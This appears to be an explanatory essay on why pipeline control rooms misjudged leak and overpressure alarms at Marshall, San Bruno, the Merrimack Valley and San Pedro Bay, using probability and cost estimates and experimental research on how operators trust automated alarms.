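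Finally, after almost an hour of pumping at about 396,000 gallons an hour, the Sarnia terminal had received only 71,062 gallons, about 18 percent of an hour's flow at that rate. Another procedure required staff to treat a difference of more than 10 percent between the volumes pumped and received as a confirmed leak.

Column separation could explain part of that difference but not all of it. The shift lead told the supervisor that the crew had pumped in about 1,600 cubic meters and taken out 270, and that about 632 had drained from the line during the shutdown. That left about 700 cubic meters, or 184,000 gallons, that neither delivery nor refilling could account for. The shift lead remarked that they had either packed the oil into the line somewhere or "put it on the ground". The analyst answered that the oil was still filling the line.

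### Which alarms to compare it with

The crew's first assumption was still a natural one. In 2010, Enbridge's analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about alarms per 12-hour shift, or between 1,200 and 3,100 a year for the whole control room. If, for illustration, one call a year concerned a rupture, the chance that any particular call did would be between 0.03 and 0.09 percent. The night analyst estimated that column separation accounted for three calls in five.

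In the two years to mid-July 2010, Enbridge attributed only three leak alarms on Line 6B to column separation. All three involved places beyond Stockbridge, and none was near Marshall. The shift lead nevertheless told the supervisor that they had column separation at Marshall "quite often".

To compare the two explanations, let *R* be the yearly rate of ruptures that would set off such an alarm, and *C* the yearly rate of column separations that would do so. If those are the only candidates, the probability of a rupture is

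*p* = *R* / (*R* + *C*)

*C* may be above zero even if no events were counted in two years. One statistical convention treats a count of zero as half an event, which gives 0.25 a year. A more cautious choice is 1.5 a year, since even at that rate there would be a 5 percent chance of two years without an event.

The estimate of *R* starts from the 1,401 spills from liquid pipelines reported between 1988 and 1994, about 200 a year, according to the Volpe Center, a research center of the US Department of Transportation. If the country had 160,000 miles of such pipelines and one spill in ten was large enough to set off the alarm, the 142 miles from Griffith to Marshall would have a rupture of that size about 0.018 times a year, or once in 56 years. The resulting probability is between 1 and 7 percent.

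The pressure readings raise the probability of a rupture further. Suppose a pressure still near zero after an hour of pumping is 20 times as likely with a rupture as with a harmless cause. This factor is also only illustrative.

| Comparison group | Chance of a rupture, from the alarm alone | Chance after an hour of near-zero pressure |
|---|---|---|
| All calls to Enbridge's analysts | 0.03–0.09% | 0.6–1.7% |
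| Column separations near Marshall | 1–7% | 19–59% |

Given the same alarm and pressure, one crew could believe a rupture was very unlikely and another that it was more likely than not.

One objection to the second row is that any alarm looks rare if it is described narrowly enough, for instance as an alarm on a Sunday evening in July. Location is a better reason for narrowing the group than date or time, because column separation depends on terrain and the crew could look up the elevations beforehand. The restart was also unusual because the Niles pumps were out of service and could not help raise the pressure, which would justify a factor lower than 20. But the day operator told his shift leads that he had started Line 6B without Niles before.

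### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A crew does not have to think a rupture likely before shutting down, because the two possible mistakes differ so much in cost. Let *S* be the cost of a needless shutdown and *L* the extra loss from pumping into a ruptured line. Shutting down is cheaper on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, which means when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*)

Enbridge reported $13.2 million in lost revenue from the accident. The line was idle for 63 days, so each day of shutdown cost about $210,000, and a day should be long enough to inspect the suspect stretch. By October 2011 the company put the cost of the cleanup and emergency response at about $767 million. If this cost was proportional to the volume spilled, which is a rough assumption, the 81 percent spilled during the restarts cost about $621 million. On these figures, a one-day shutdown costs less than the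 expected cleanup if the chance of a leak is above about 0.03 percent, or one in 3,000.

Nobody in the control room could have known that figure in advance, and the company's experience at Grand Rapids suggested a much smaller loss. Cleanup there had cost about $4.40 a gallon, compared with about $900 at Marshall. At the 1991 price, without adjusting for inflation, cleaning up the oil pumped during the restarts would have cost only $3 million, which raises the threshold to 6.5 percent, or about one chance in 15.

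With the Grand Rapids costs, whether a crew would stop or carry on after an hour of near-zero pressure depends on which past events it uses for comparison. A crew that considered all analyst calls would put the chance of a rupture below 2 percent and carry on, while one that considered only column separations near Marshall would put it at 19 percent or more and stop. With Marshall's actual costs, both crews should stop.

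Not every alarm justifies a day's shutdown. At the 2010 rate of calls, shutting down for a day each time would have cost between $250 million and $650 million a year, if other lines earned as much as Line 6B. Analysts can settle most alarms in a few minutes with cheaper checks, and a firm 10-minute limit gives them time to do so while capping the loss if they are wrong. Line 6B was already shut down before the second restart, and keeping it shut while somebody walked the line would have cost about $9,000 an hour.

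Enbridge's control-room operators had the authority to stop a line without fear of punishment, but in practice staff had grown used to exceeding the ten-minute limit, one operator told investigators. The NTSB compared this with how NASA came to accept departures from its own requirements before the loss of the shuttle Challenger. It recommended that Enbridge train its control-room staff together, as airlines train crews, and that PHMSA require such training across the industry.

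Enbridge added technical specialists to the control room, required written handovers and retrained staff on the 10-minute limit. It also told its analysts to report only whether an alarm was valid. That stopped them from proposing restarts, but the crew still wasn't given the reasons for their conclusion. Eleven years later, leak alarms began on the San Pedro Bay pipeline off California. NTSB found that the response included 14 hours of troubleshooting before the final shutdown.

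## False low readings at Milpitas in 2010 and in the Merrimack Valley in 2018

On September 9, 2010, false low pressure readings caused valves to open fully at a gas terminal in Milpitas, California. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) used the terminal to control the pressure in Line 132, a 30-inch pipe that carried gas north towards San Francisco. That afternoon, workers were working on the terminal's backup power supply. According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2010), the supply to the SCADA equipment fell from 24 volts to about 7. The NTSB first thought that the regulating valve had lost its signal altogether, but concluded in its final report that pressure sensors short of power had given a false low reading. These sensors were on the right pipe, unlike the sensing lines at El Paso.

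A separate valve, which needed no electronic signal, then limited the pressure. The California Public Utilities Commission put the limit at about 386 psi in one account and at least 396 psi in another, both below the 400 psi that PG&E gave as the line's maximum. The valve therefore worked, but a badly welded section from 1956 was too weak for a pressure that PG&E considered safe. The line burst in San Bruno at 6:11 p.m., and the explosion and fire killed eight people.

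Control-room staff received high-pressure alarms at 5:25, three minutes after the valves opened, and an operator told the workers beside the valves at Milpitas, who had not noticed. When adjustments at the terminal failed to bring the pressure down, the staff remotely lowered the setpoints for the lines that fed it. The NTSB judged this first response appropriate but criticized the preparation. A technician had telephoned twice that afternoon to ask how the work would affect the equipment, which somebody should have worked out in advance. PG&E could have locked the valves in position until the work was finished.

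### A main replaced in stages

In 2016, Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource, began replacing old low-pressure mains around South Union Street in Lawrence with plastic ones. The network dated from the early 1900s, and 14 regulator stations supplied it. The one on Winthrop Avenue was at the south end of the project. Its worker and monitor regulators each had a sensing line, and both lines ended in the cast-iron main that the company planned to abandon.

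Crews finished laying the plastic main in late 2016 and connected it to the network, according to the NTSB. The city then restricted work in the area because of street paving, which delayed the project for more than a year. Meanwhile, gas could pass between the two mains, so the pressure in the iron main was still a good proxy for the pressure in the plastic one. When work resumed in 2018, crews moved the side streets over to the plastic main one connection at a time. Twelve of these tie-ins went smoothly, but they had all left the iron main in service, so their success was no evidence that the next job, which would take it out of service, would also go smoothly.

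A company coordinator and four contractors did that job on September 13, 2018. They later said they had found normal pressure throughout the network just before the final step. The pressure was bound to be normal, because the sensing lines were still connected to the network. Shortly before 4 p.m., the crew closed the valves on a two-inch bypass pipe that joined the mains, then cut the pipe. Pressure in the iron main fell, and both regulators at Winthrop Avenue, half a mile away, opened fully.

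Within minutes, a gauge on the plastic main rose above its expected reading, and a fitting blew off into a worker's hand. The El Paso crew had ended its accident by reopening the fitting that isolated the main, but the Lawrence crew had already cut its bypass, so it had no quick way to reconnect the sensing lines. The Lawrence crew plugged the leak and saw smoke rising in several directions.

Fires and explosions damaged 131 structures, including at least five homes that were destroyed. Leonel Rondon, 18, died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the vehicle he was sitting in. Twenty-two people went to hospital, and officials asked more than 50,000 to evacuate.

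### Thirty-three minutes

NiSource monitored the network from a control room in Columbus, Ohio. The SCADA system there displayed pressures in the Merrimack Valley, but staff could not use it to open or close valves.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:57 | SCADA records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04 | First high-pressure alarm, at South Lawrence: 15.02 inches of water column |
| 4:05 | Second high-pressure alarm, in Andover: 16.94 inches |
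| 4:06 | The control-room operator calls the on-call technician, who alerts colleagues |
| 4:07 | An alarm in Andover indicates a rapid change in pressure |
| 4:08 | An alarm in Andover indicates that pressure has reached the permitted maximum |
| 4:11 | The Lawrence fire department learns of the emergency |
| 4:16 | The on-call technician reports smoke and explosions |
| 4:30 | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears gas rushing through the regulators, turns down both setpoints and isolates the regulators |

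Unlike the crew at Marshall, nobody in Columbus explained the alarms away. The first alarm sounded seven minutes after the first recorded rise in pressure, and the operator called two minutes later. Traveling and searching took another 24 minutes, so the technician's discovery at Winthrop Avenue came 33 minutes after that first rise. The technicians had 14 stations to check because the alarms showed that pressure was too high but not where the gas was coming in. Better interpretation of the readings might have sent them straight to Winthrop Avenue, but they would still have had to drive there.

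An alarm triggered by how fast pressure changes can, in principle, sound before the pressure crosses a fixed limit. *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division*, by Morris, Foss and Reiger (2013), lawyers for California's enforcement staff, points out that PG&E's system had no such alarms in 2010. NiSource had one, but it sounded ten minutes after the pressure began to rise and after two fixed-limit alarms.

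With remotely operated valves, the control room could have cut off the gas at 4:06, five minutes before the Lawrence fire department's recorded time of notification. But the operator would have had to shut down all 14 stations or guess which one was at fault.

Pressure was still dangerously high after the technician isolated the regulators. At 5:19, a gauge at a house near the work site showed 2.5 psi, almost six times normal pressure. Columbia Gas's field operations leader then recommended shutting down the whole network, but he had to ask the engineering department which valves to close. Workers had closed them all by 7:24. He was also responsible for keeping the fire departments informed, but their commanders waited hours for information. State officials asked for maps of the gas network but did not get them in time, so they evacuated a larger area than necessary and cut off its electricity.

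### Two pressures moving in opposite directions

At 4:05 the pressure in Andover was almost 17 inches and rising, while the pressure in the sensing lines at Winthrop Avenue had been falling since the crew closed the bypass. Both readings were accurate, so they must have come from different networks.

Gas loses pressure as it flows through pipes, so pressures at two points in a connected network differ, but they tend to move together. A surge in demand lowers both, and a regulator stuck open raises both. If one climbs steadily while the other drops towards zero, the two points are probably no longer connected.

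Comparing pressures at the station and in Andover could also have given an earlier warning than a limit on high pressure. Suppose the two normally differ by no more than three inches. An alarm based on that difference would sound when pressure in the iron main had fallen from 12 inches to about 9. By then the regulators would have only begun to open, and pressure in the rest of the network might hardly have risen. The actual alarm in South Lawrence sounded when pressure in the network was already three inches too high.

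Software can make such comparisons automatically, but in 2018 no system compared the two measurements. The regulators took their pressure readings directly from the sensing lines and received no data from SCADA. The alarms in Columbus came from other parts of the network, and the control-room operator had no indication that the Winthrop Avenue regulators were sensing falling pressure.

The sensing lines at the other 13 stations were presumably still on live mains, so the regulators there should have been closing as the pressure rose. Flow readings from all 14 stations would then have shown one supplying far more gas than usual and the others very little, which would have identified the faulty station without anyone having to visit the other 13.

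### A notice with a 25-foot limit

NiSource had described this kind of failure in 2015, in a company-wide notice on digging near regulator stations that it issued after the near miss in Frankfort, Kentucky. The company warned that a broken sensing line would make a regulator open and might lead to a "catastrophic event". The same would happen, it said, if a closed valve or another obstruction cut the regulator off from the pressure it was supposed to sense.

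But the instructions covered only digging. Crews had to consult the measurement and regulation department, which maintained the regulators, before excavating within 25 feet of a station with sensing lines. If the work might damage a sensing line, someone from that department had to stand by. The South Union Street crew was more than 2,000 feet from the Winthrop Avenue station, so the instructions did not apply.

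A radius of 25 feet is a sensible precaution against a backhoe, but it doesn't protect against a crew isolating a main, which can happen anywhere along the pipe. The company had responded to a warning about losing pressure readings with a rule that covered only one way of losing them, much as the response to Centralia had concentrated on excavation.

The field engineer who planned the project had received training on the notice. He had about a year's experience when he took on the project in 2015. He told investigators that his plans usually left out sensing lines unless a job involved replacing a regulator station.

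Columbia Gas also held "constructability reviews," in which engineers and construction staff checked a plan for errors and omissions. They signed the review for South Union Street in March 2016, held a second in January 2017 and signed the second one again in December 2017. The form had a line for the measurement and regulation department, but the signature was optional and nobody from the department signed. The department's two technicians in the Lawrence area had more than 45 years of experience between them.

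Some people knew that the lines had to be moved. In October 2016, the construction leader in Lawrence wrote to the measurement and regulation department that his crew would "eventually" move the lines to the new pipe. The recipient had left the company by the time of the accident. The construction leader signed the later reviews even though the plan contained no instruction to move the lines.

In sworn statements, other staff described conversations on the subject. A contract inspector said that he and the construction leader had agreed to discuss the move in more detail later. The field engineer said that he had spoken to the measurement and regulation department and believed afterwards that the engineers had nothing more to do. These statements are weaker evidence than the email because they relied on memory, and the inspector signed his 231 days after the accident.

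The electronic map the engineer used for planning did not include the sensing lines. NiSource later listed six other sets of records that had information about them, including books that technicians carried in their vehicles. A supervisor said staff called the old books "our bibles", although they were no longer supposed to have them.

The engineer's superiors did not look for the missing step either. His immediate manager said he did not examine every step of every project. The director of field engineering, who had to approve the work because it cost more than $1 million, reviewed it only in general terms.

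A current and a former Columbia Gas employee told the NTSB that staff from the measurement and regulation department had sometimes helped during work on live mains, to reduce the risk of overpressure. NiSource denied that this had ever been a policy or practice, and supplied sworn statements from 18 employees. The NTSB found no document to support the two employees' account.

Columbia Gas had also received a warning from the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, which fined it $75,000 over an overpressure event in Taunton in 2016. The department found that the company had failed to keep dirt out of the regulators and that the system's design did not prevent accidental overpressure. The list of earlier overpressure events that NiSource sent to the NTSB after the 2018 accident does not include this one.

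### The company's explanation

The NTSB named Columbia Gas's weak engineering management as the probable cause and the network's inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing factor. It ruled out faulty equipment and crew error because the pressure regulators had passed their tests and the contractors had followed their written instructions.

NiSource acknowledged that the plan had not dealt with the sensing lines, but also pointed to the city's "unprecedented suspension" of the work. During the delay, almost all the project's staff had changed, and the 2016 team had not passed on what it knew. The NTSB replied that the delay had no effect on the accident, because the result would have been the same if the crew had carried out the same plan two years earlier.

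That finding overstates the evidence. At least one person on the 2016 team knew that the lines had to move, and he might have had them moved if the work had not been interrupted. But he might also have done nothing, as he did when he signed the reviews. Either way, NiSource's explanation does not excuse the plan, because if a change of staff could remove the only protection against a disaster, a resignation or a long illness might have done the same.

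### What a second device has to sense

In urgent recommendations two months after the accident, the NTSB suggested precautions for work on mains, including relief valves, temporary shutoff valves, and staff at critical points who could close valves by hand. NiSource told the agency in 2019 that it was installing automatic pressure-control equipment and remote monitoring on every low-pressure network it owned. It replaced the damaged Merrimack Valley network with a high-pressure one, which has a regulator at every building.

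A relief valve at Winthrop Avenue would have had to vent gas in the middle of a city, as much as two wide-open regulators could pass from a 75 psi supply. An automatic shutoff valve needs no vent, but it would also have failed if its installers had followed the practice of the time and connected it to the iron main.

The shutoff valve's sensing line is safer on the station's outlet pipe, because all the gas leaving the regulators passes through it. The gas moves fast there, which makes its pressure a less accurate guide to the pressure in the mains under the streets, but the valve only has to detect a pressure far above normal. It can do that no matter which main a crew later abandons.

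The main objection to automatic shutoff is that a valve may close when nothing is wrong. In winter, customers then lose their heating, and restoring the supply is slow because workers have to enter each building and check that no unlit burner is open. Concern about cutting off customers can also make people slower to close valves. More than an hour after the San Bruno rupture, a supervisor asked whether the control room would close valves remotely. According to the NTSB, a control-room operator answered that staff would rather lose as few customers as possible and have mechanics close valves by hand. Two minutes later, a supervisor at the scene asked for the remote valves to be closed, and the control room closed them. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas, which the NTSB called excessive.

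A rough comparison suggests how often a shutoff valve could close by mistake before it did more harm than good. It includes only lost gas service and assumes that the valve would prevent every accident caused by a lost reading. In the Merrimack Valley, 8,447 customers lost their gas, and most had it back within 94 days. If the average customer waited half that time, the accident caused about 400,000 customer-days of lost service.

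NiSource's 2012 accident in Wellston, Ohio, can be used to estimate how much service a mistaken closure would interrupt. About 300 customers there had no gas for 14 hours, or 175 customer-days. The Merrimack Valley accident interrupted about 2,300 times as much service. NiSource had one accident like Merrimack Valley's in roughly 11,000 system-years (732 systems over 15 years). On these figures, the valve would interrupt as much service as it saved if it closed by mistake about once every five years.

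This estimate leaves out the death, the injuries and the burned homes. Counting them would justify a valve that closed by mistake more often. But an accident rate based on one accident is very uncertain. If the true rate were a fifth as high, the valve would be justified only if it closed by mistake no more than about once in 25 years. Stopping the whole supply would cut off more customers in a larger network, although closing a single station in a network of 14 might cut off none.

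Companies can reduce mistaken closures by setting the valve's limit well above the normal range, or avoid them by using a relief valve where there is room to vent the gas.

### Reviewing a change before making it

Even a well-placed device can stop protecting a system when somebody changes the pipes around it. A procedure called management of change is meant to prevent this. Before altering a system, the company works out what the change will affect and gets approval from the people responsible for the affected parts. The NTSB found that NiSource had no such procedure for construction and maintenance work on its pipelines.

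One method for such a review is failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers developed in the 1950s. It involves listing each part of a system, the ways it can fail, and the consequences of each failure. For Winthrop Avenue, one entry might have been that if the iron main is isolated, both regulators sense falling pressure and open, and no device limits the pressure. The agency concluded that a formal analysis like this would have revealed the danger.

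That is plausible, but the 2015 notice gives some reason for caution. NiSource had already identified the failure and its effect, but it chose a precaution that covered only digging. An analysis helps only if somebody checks that the precautions cover every listed cause.

NiSource's new procedures require a licensed professional engineer to approve the plan for any project with more than two tie-ins on a distribution main, any new pipeline that needs a temporary bypass, and any work that interrupts the flow at a regulator station's outlet. The South Union Street project would have needed this approval because of its tie-ins and its bypass. Planners can apply these criteria without recognizing a danger to the regulators. The company also located and mapped the sensing lines of all 2,072 regulator runs (sets of regulators in series) on its low-pressure networks.

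Massachusetts had exempted gas companies from the usual requirement that a licensed engineer approve their plans. It ended the exemption in December 2018, and the NTSB urged 34 other states to do the same. The benefit of a license alone is doubtful, because two of the managers who approved the South Union Street project already held one. But neither had to seal the plans or take personal responsibility for them, and having to do so might have made them read the plans more closely.

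### The federal rule since 2020

The NTSB found that the two regulators at the Winthrop Avenue station met the federal requirement that no "single incident" should disable both, although closing the valves on one bypass had disabled them. In 2019, it therefore asked PHMSA to require low-pressure networks to have protection that a single human error or equipment failure could not defeat.

Congress passed the Leonel Rondon Pipeline Safety Act in 2020 as part of a larger pipeline law. The agency proposed regulations to carry it out in PHMSA's *Safety of Gas Distribution Pipelines and Other Pipeline Safety Initiatives* (2023). The trade account in energyworldnet's *The Distribution Rule Advances* (2026) describes the main requirements for pressure control:

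- New, replaced, relocated or otherwise changed regulator stations on low-pressure networks would need a second means of overpressure protection and remote pressure monitoring.
- Companies would have to confirm that existing networks had both, or take other measures against overpressure.
- A management-of-change procedure would cover significant changes that affect pressure control, and a qualified person would have to certify the construction plans.
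- During construction that might cause overpressure, a qualified person would have to be present and watch the gas pressure.
- Companies would have to keep records of regulator setpoints and the locations of sensing lines.

PHMSA's gas advisory committee considered the proposal on May 28, 2026. The government had disbanded and re-formed the committee before the meeting, and only four of its 15 members had served on it before. The committee supported every part of the proposal but attached conditions to most. Members asked the agency to reconsider its cost analysis and deadlines, and to limit the rule to what Congress had required.

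The gas industry objected mainly to the pace and the paperwork. In a September webinar summarized by ITS (2026), a training company, Erin Kurilla of the American Public Gas Association discussed the effect on publicly owned utilities, most of which are small. Companies had objected strongly to a one-year deadline for evaluating their stations. They also disliked having to wait for PHMSA to state that it had no objection before they could use an alternative, a process critics call "Mother May I". Management of change would be new to many of the country's roughly 1,500 gas distribution companies.

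PHMSA is considering several concessions in response. Existing stations would get much more time for upgrades. Companies could use an alternative where a second device was impracticable or where they planned to replace the network. Existing networks could use mechanical pressure devices instead of remote monitoring. These changes would cut costs for small utilities, but a mechanical device that only draws a chart would not alert a distant control room.

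Other changes under consideration could weaken the protection against a lost reading. One would let companies count two devices of the same type as two means of protection. A second monitor regulator could then satisfy the rule even if its sensing line ended in the same main as the others. The NTSB's wording would rule this out, because a single error could still defeat all of them. PHMSA is also considering dropping a separate requirement to minimize the risk of overpressure. Its reason is that the "single incident" rule already covers it, but Winthrop Avenue had complied with that rule.

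The limits on management of change pose a similar difficulty. Kurilla reported the committee's concern that "if everything is significant, then nothing is significant", and reviewing every small repair would waste time. But a rule that covers only changes to pressure control depends on somebody noticing the danger before the review begins, and the South Union Street planners did not recognize their project as such a change. NiSource's tests for temporary bypasses and multiple tie-ins avoid this problem, as would a requirement to check whether any sensing line ends in the pipe that a crew is about to isolate.

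The proposal would also exempt stations with remote monitoring or automatic shutoff valves from having a qualified person on site during construction. Remote monitoring offers much less protection than a suitable shutoff valve, which can stop the gas by itself. The control room staff in Columbus could see the pressure rise but had to wait for a technician to drive to the station. PHMSA is also considering removing the explicit requirement that the person on site have authority to stop the work. The committee nevertheless supported this part of the rule without conditions.

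PHMSA had not published a final rule by August 2026. Its *PIPES Act 2020 Web Chart* (2026) then listed December 14, 2026, as the planned publication date, but in September Kurilla estimated the second quarter of 2027. She expected companies to have until about January 2028 to meet the most demanding requirements, more than nine years after the accident.

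## When to believe an alarm: San Pedro Bay in 2021 and the experiments

The control-room operator in the Merrimack Valley called for help within two minutes of the first alarm. Three years later, the crew of an oil platform off southern California received eight leak alarms in a little over 13 hours and treated them all as false.

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline carries crude oil 17.3 miles from Platform Elly to a pump station in Long Beach. Beta Offshore ran it from a control room on the platform. According to NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024), two container ships dragged their anchors across the pipe in a storm in January 2021 and moved part of it by as much as 105 feet. Nobody told Beta about the anchor strikes. Ordinary changes in pressure then enlarged a crack in the damaged section until the pipe gave way on October 1.

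### Eight alarms and seven restarts

The crew already had other problems that afternoon. A tank that separates water from oil had malfunctioned, and the liquid in the pipeline was about half water instead of the usual 0.5 percent. The radio link to shore also kept failing and set off six communication alarms in one two-hour period. The crew repaired the tank at about 4 p.m. Ten minutes later, the leak-detection software raised its first alarm and gave the location as "Mile 0", the platform end of the line.

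The two control-room operators assumed that the water had caused a false alarm. They kept one pump running for an hour, stopped it when the software's leak indicators kept rising, waited half an hour and started again. The NTSB's timeline, in which some times are approximate, gives this sequence:

| Pump restarted | Leak alarm | Pump stopped | Minutes of pumping after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
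| Already running | 4:10 p.m. | 5:10 p.m. | 60 |
| 5:40 p.m. | 5:52 p.m. | 5:53 p.m. | 1 |
| 7:03 p.m. | 7:15 p.m. | 7:42 p.m. | 27 |
| 8:29 p.m. | 8:39 p.m. | 8:43 p.m. | 4 |
| 9:12 p.m. | 9:23 p.m. | 9:24 p.m. | 1 |
| 9:44 p.m. | 10:01 p.m. | 10:33 p.m. | 32 |
| 11:15 p.m. | 11:30 p.m. | 2:20 a.m. | 170 |
| 5:11 a.m. | 5:28 a.m. | 6:04 a.m. | 36 |

A new alarm sounded within 10 to 17 minutes of every restart. The day operator told investigators that he had attributed the first alarm to "just a regular loss of communication", but random radio failures would not recur so regularly. The NTSB found no correlation between the communication alarms and the leak alarms. The regular pattern pointed to a lasting cause, in the pipe or in the software. It did not prove that there was a leak, since the readings at the two ends of the line also disagree for a few minutes after any restart.

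After the seventh alarm, the crew spent two hours comparing the meter readings at each end of the pipeline by hand and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour were missing. Beta then sent a contractor's boat, whose crew searched in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights and tried to smell oil. At 5:10 a.m. they reported finding nothing, and a minute later the pump was running again. In daylight, the same boat found a slick a mile and a half long.

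The night search was a much weaker test than the meter comparison. Suppose the crew had put the chance of a leak at 50 percent because of the missing oil, and that a search by flashlight had a 30 percent chance of finding a leak if there was one. After an unsuccessful search, the chance of a leak would still be 41 percent.

Other people had noticed the oil long before. A ship's crew reported a slick to the Coast Guard at 6:30 p.m., and a satellite image taken at 6:58 also showed what might be oil. The federal center that collects spill reports received both but did not know the source and had no duty to inform Beta. As at Marshall, the lack of a call to the control room was weak evidence that there was no leak.

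The pipe lost an estimated 588 barrels (about 25,000 gallons), and the damage came to $160 million. PHMSA estimated that only about 34 barrels had escaped five minutes after the first alarm. That figure probably includes oil lost before the alarm, because at a rate of 34 barrels every five minutes, all 588 would have escaped in under an hour and a half. Closing the valves at once would have kept most of the oil out of the sea, but it might not have prevented most of the $160 million in damage. The damage was about $6,500 a gallon, seven times the cost per gallon at Marshall, so much of it may have had little to do with the size of the spill.

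### A correct alarm with the wrong location

The alarm correctly indicated that oil was missing but gave the wrong location. Because the screen showed Mile 0, a worker inspected the platform's pumps, meters and pipe down to the waterline, and found no oil. The crew took each clean inspection as further evidence of a false alarm, but the inspections tested only whether the leak was at the platform and provided little evidence about the other 17 miles of pipe.

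According to Beta's own spill plan, the estimated location of a leak above 20 percent of the flow was accurate to within 5 percent of the distance between the two nearest pressure meters. Errors were larger for smaller leaks. This line had one meter at each end, so 5 percent was almost nine-tenths of a mile. Beta therefore had reason to distrust the "Mile 0" location, which could be off by that much along the undersea pipe even for a large leak.

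The software's method is proprietary, but a simplified calculation illustrates why small leaks are hard to place. Suppose that pressure falls along the pipe in proportion to the flow, by an amount *a* per mile for each unit of flow. Oil enters at a rate *q*₁, some escapes at a distance *x* from the platform, and the rest travels on at a rate *q*₂. Over a pipe of length *L*, the total fall in pressure is

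Δ*p* = *a*[*q*₁*x* + *q*₂(*L* − *x*)]

and the leak is therefore at

*x* = (Δ*p*/*a* − *q*₂*L*) / (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

The bottom of the fraction is the size of the leak, so a small leak magnifies any error in the top. If 5 percent of the flow is escaping, a 1 percent error in *a* moves the calculated location by about a fifth of the pipe's length, or 3.5 miles. A 5 percent error could move it past the end of the pipe, and a program that then displayed the nearest possible point would show Mile 0 or Mile 17.3. The value of *a* depends on the liquid, and the pipeline was half full of water. Detecting a leak depends mainly on the meters at each end and hardly at all on *a*, so the water could make the calculated location wrong while the alarm remained reliable.

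The more the crew could trust the alarm's location for the leak, the more finding no leak at the platform should have reassured them. Suppose they thought the alarm had a 10 percent chance of being real. If they were 90 percent sure that any leak was at the platform, finding nothing there would cut the chance of a leak to about 1 percent. If they were only 20 percent sure, the chance would still be about 8 percent. The night operator believed that the software indicated a leak on the platform.

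Beta has since installed leak-detection software designed for the properties of its own crude oil, to locate leaks more accurately. None of the NTSB's six recommendations dealt with how a location should appear on the screen. A range, such as "between Mile 0 and Mile 9", would have made it clear that inspecting the platform could not rule out a leak.

### What training could have changed

Beta's emergency procedure directed staff, in bold red letters, to shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the software indicated one. It also required them to close valves at three places. The crew stopped the pump eight times that night without closing a valve.

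The NTSB blamed poor training for the delay. The night operator had worked in offshore production for 43 years and the day operator had 13 years' experience with this pipeline, but neither had received formal training on the leak-detection software. Beta's parent company, Amplify Energy, said its course on the software was for the people who maintained it. Beta had no record of practicing an emergency shutdown in the previous five years. The day operator had slept only about two hours, but the NTSB gave less weight to fatigue because his experienced colleague had agreed with him. PHMSA proposed a penalty of about $3.4 million, which Amplify was still contesting in October 2023.

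Better training would probably have helped, but Enbridge's operators practiced on simulated leaks every year and still restarted the line at Marshall. The San Pedro Bay crew also had a ready explanation for the alarm, and general practice would not have taught them how badly water could distort the reported leak location.

In the next large case, on November 15, 2023, an underwater pipeline in the Main Pass area of the Gulf, southeast of Venice, Louisiana, began to release about 1.1 million gallons of crude oil after the seabed shifted. NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release* describes SCADA data that indicated a leak for more than 11 hours without setting off an alarm. The control-room operator doubted the data and did not shut the line down. The NTSB compared the case with Marshall and San Pedro Bay. Third Coast, the pipeline's owner, has since added a leak alarm with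 limits based on past flow patterns. In January 2026 PHMSA proposed a fine that, according to S&P Global, was the largest in the history of pipeline safety enforcement.

An alarm would have made the leak harder to overlook, but the operator would still have had to decide whether to believe the readings.

### Following a wrong system and ignoring a right one

Psychologists have studied this question in experiments since the 1990s. People using an imperfect automatic aid can follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. Researchers distinguish compliance (acting when the aid raises an alarm) from reliance (turning to other work while the aid is silent). Frequent false alarms should weaken compliance, and frequent misses should weaken reliance.

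Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two effects stay separate. They had 32 students keep a moving target centered with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for failures. Each student did 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. One group had no aid, and the others had an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms, or prone to misses. Each faulty aid was right in 60 percent of trials.

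| Aid | Failures detected by the aid | False alarms | Students' average response time to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long to respond as students with no aid. They agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms, but apparently only after checking the gauge, and they also followed about a third of the false ones. Students whose aid tended to miss failures watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 percent of the failures it missed. False alarms also made students rely less on the aid when it was silent, since their joystick control got worse even when no alarm had sounded.

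Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. The evidence is strong on the gauge task but weak on the joystick task, where the difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant. Each group also had only eight students, and a failure occurred in every second trial. More than half the alarms from the "false-alarm-prone" aid were true, a far better record than pipeline crews are used to. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) summarizes research showing that between 85 and 99.4 percent of hospital alarms are invalid, and that staff respond measurably more slowly to the real ones. Since the students began double-checking when 44 percent of alarms were false, control-room operators probably do too.

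An often-quoted rule says that an aid may be worse than none if its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 percent. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* repeats it, and both faulty aids in the 2006 experiment were below that level. The rule is a poor guide for pipelines because real leaks are rare. Software that stays correctly silent almost all year can be more than 99 percent accurate overall even if nearly all its alarms are false.

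Later work has complicated the picture of operators who stop listening. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, used a simulated baggage-screening task with a points system that made participants themselves more cautious or more ready to raise an alarm. Participants did not favor an aid whose bias matched their own. It was still unclear why false alarms and misses affect operators differently when *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* appeared in February 2026. False alarms may damage trust more, or people may simply notice them more easily. The study examined this question with 68 participants and a simulated drone that had to avoid collisions.

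Making the aid more accurate may not be enough either. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, compared how well participants used a diagnostic aid with the best they could have done. They used it less efficiently as it became more useful. A company that buys better leak-detection software may therefore gain less than the test results suggest, because its staff will go on discounting the alarms.

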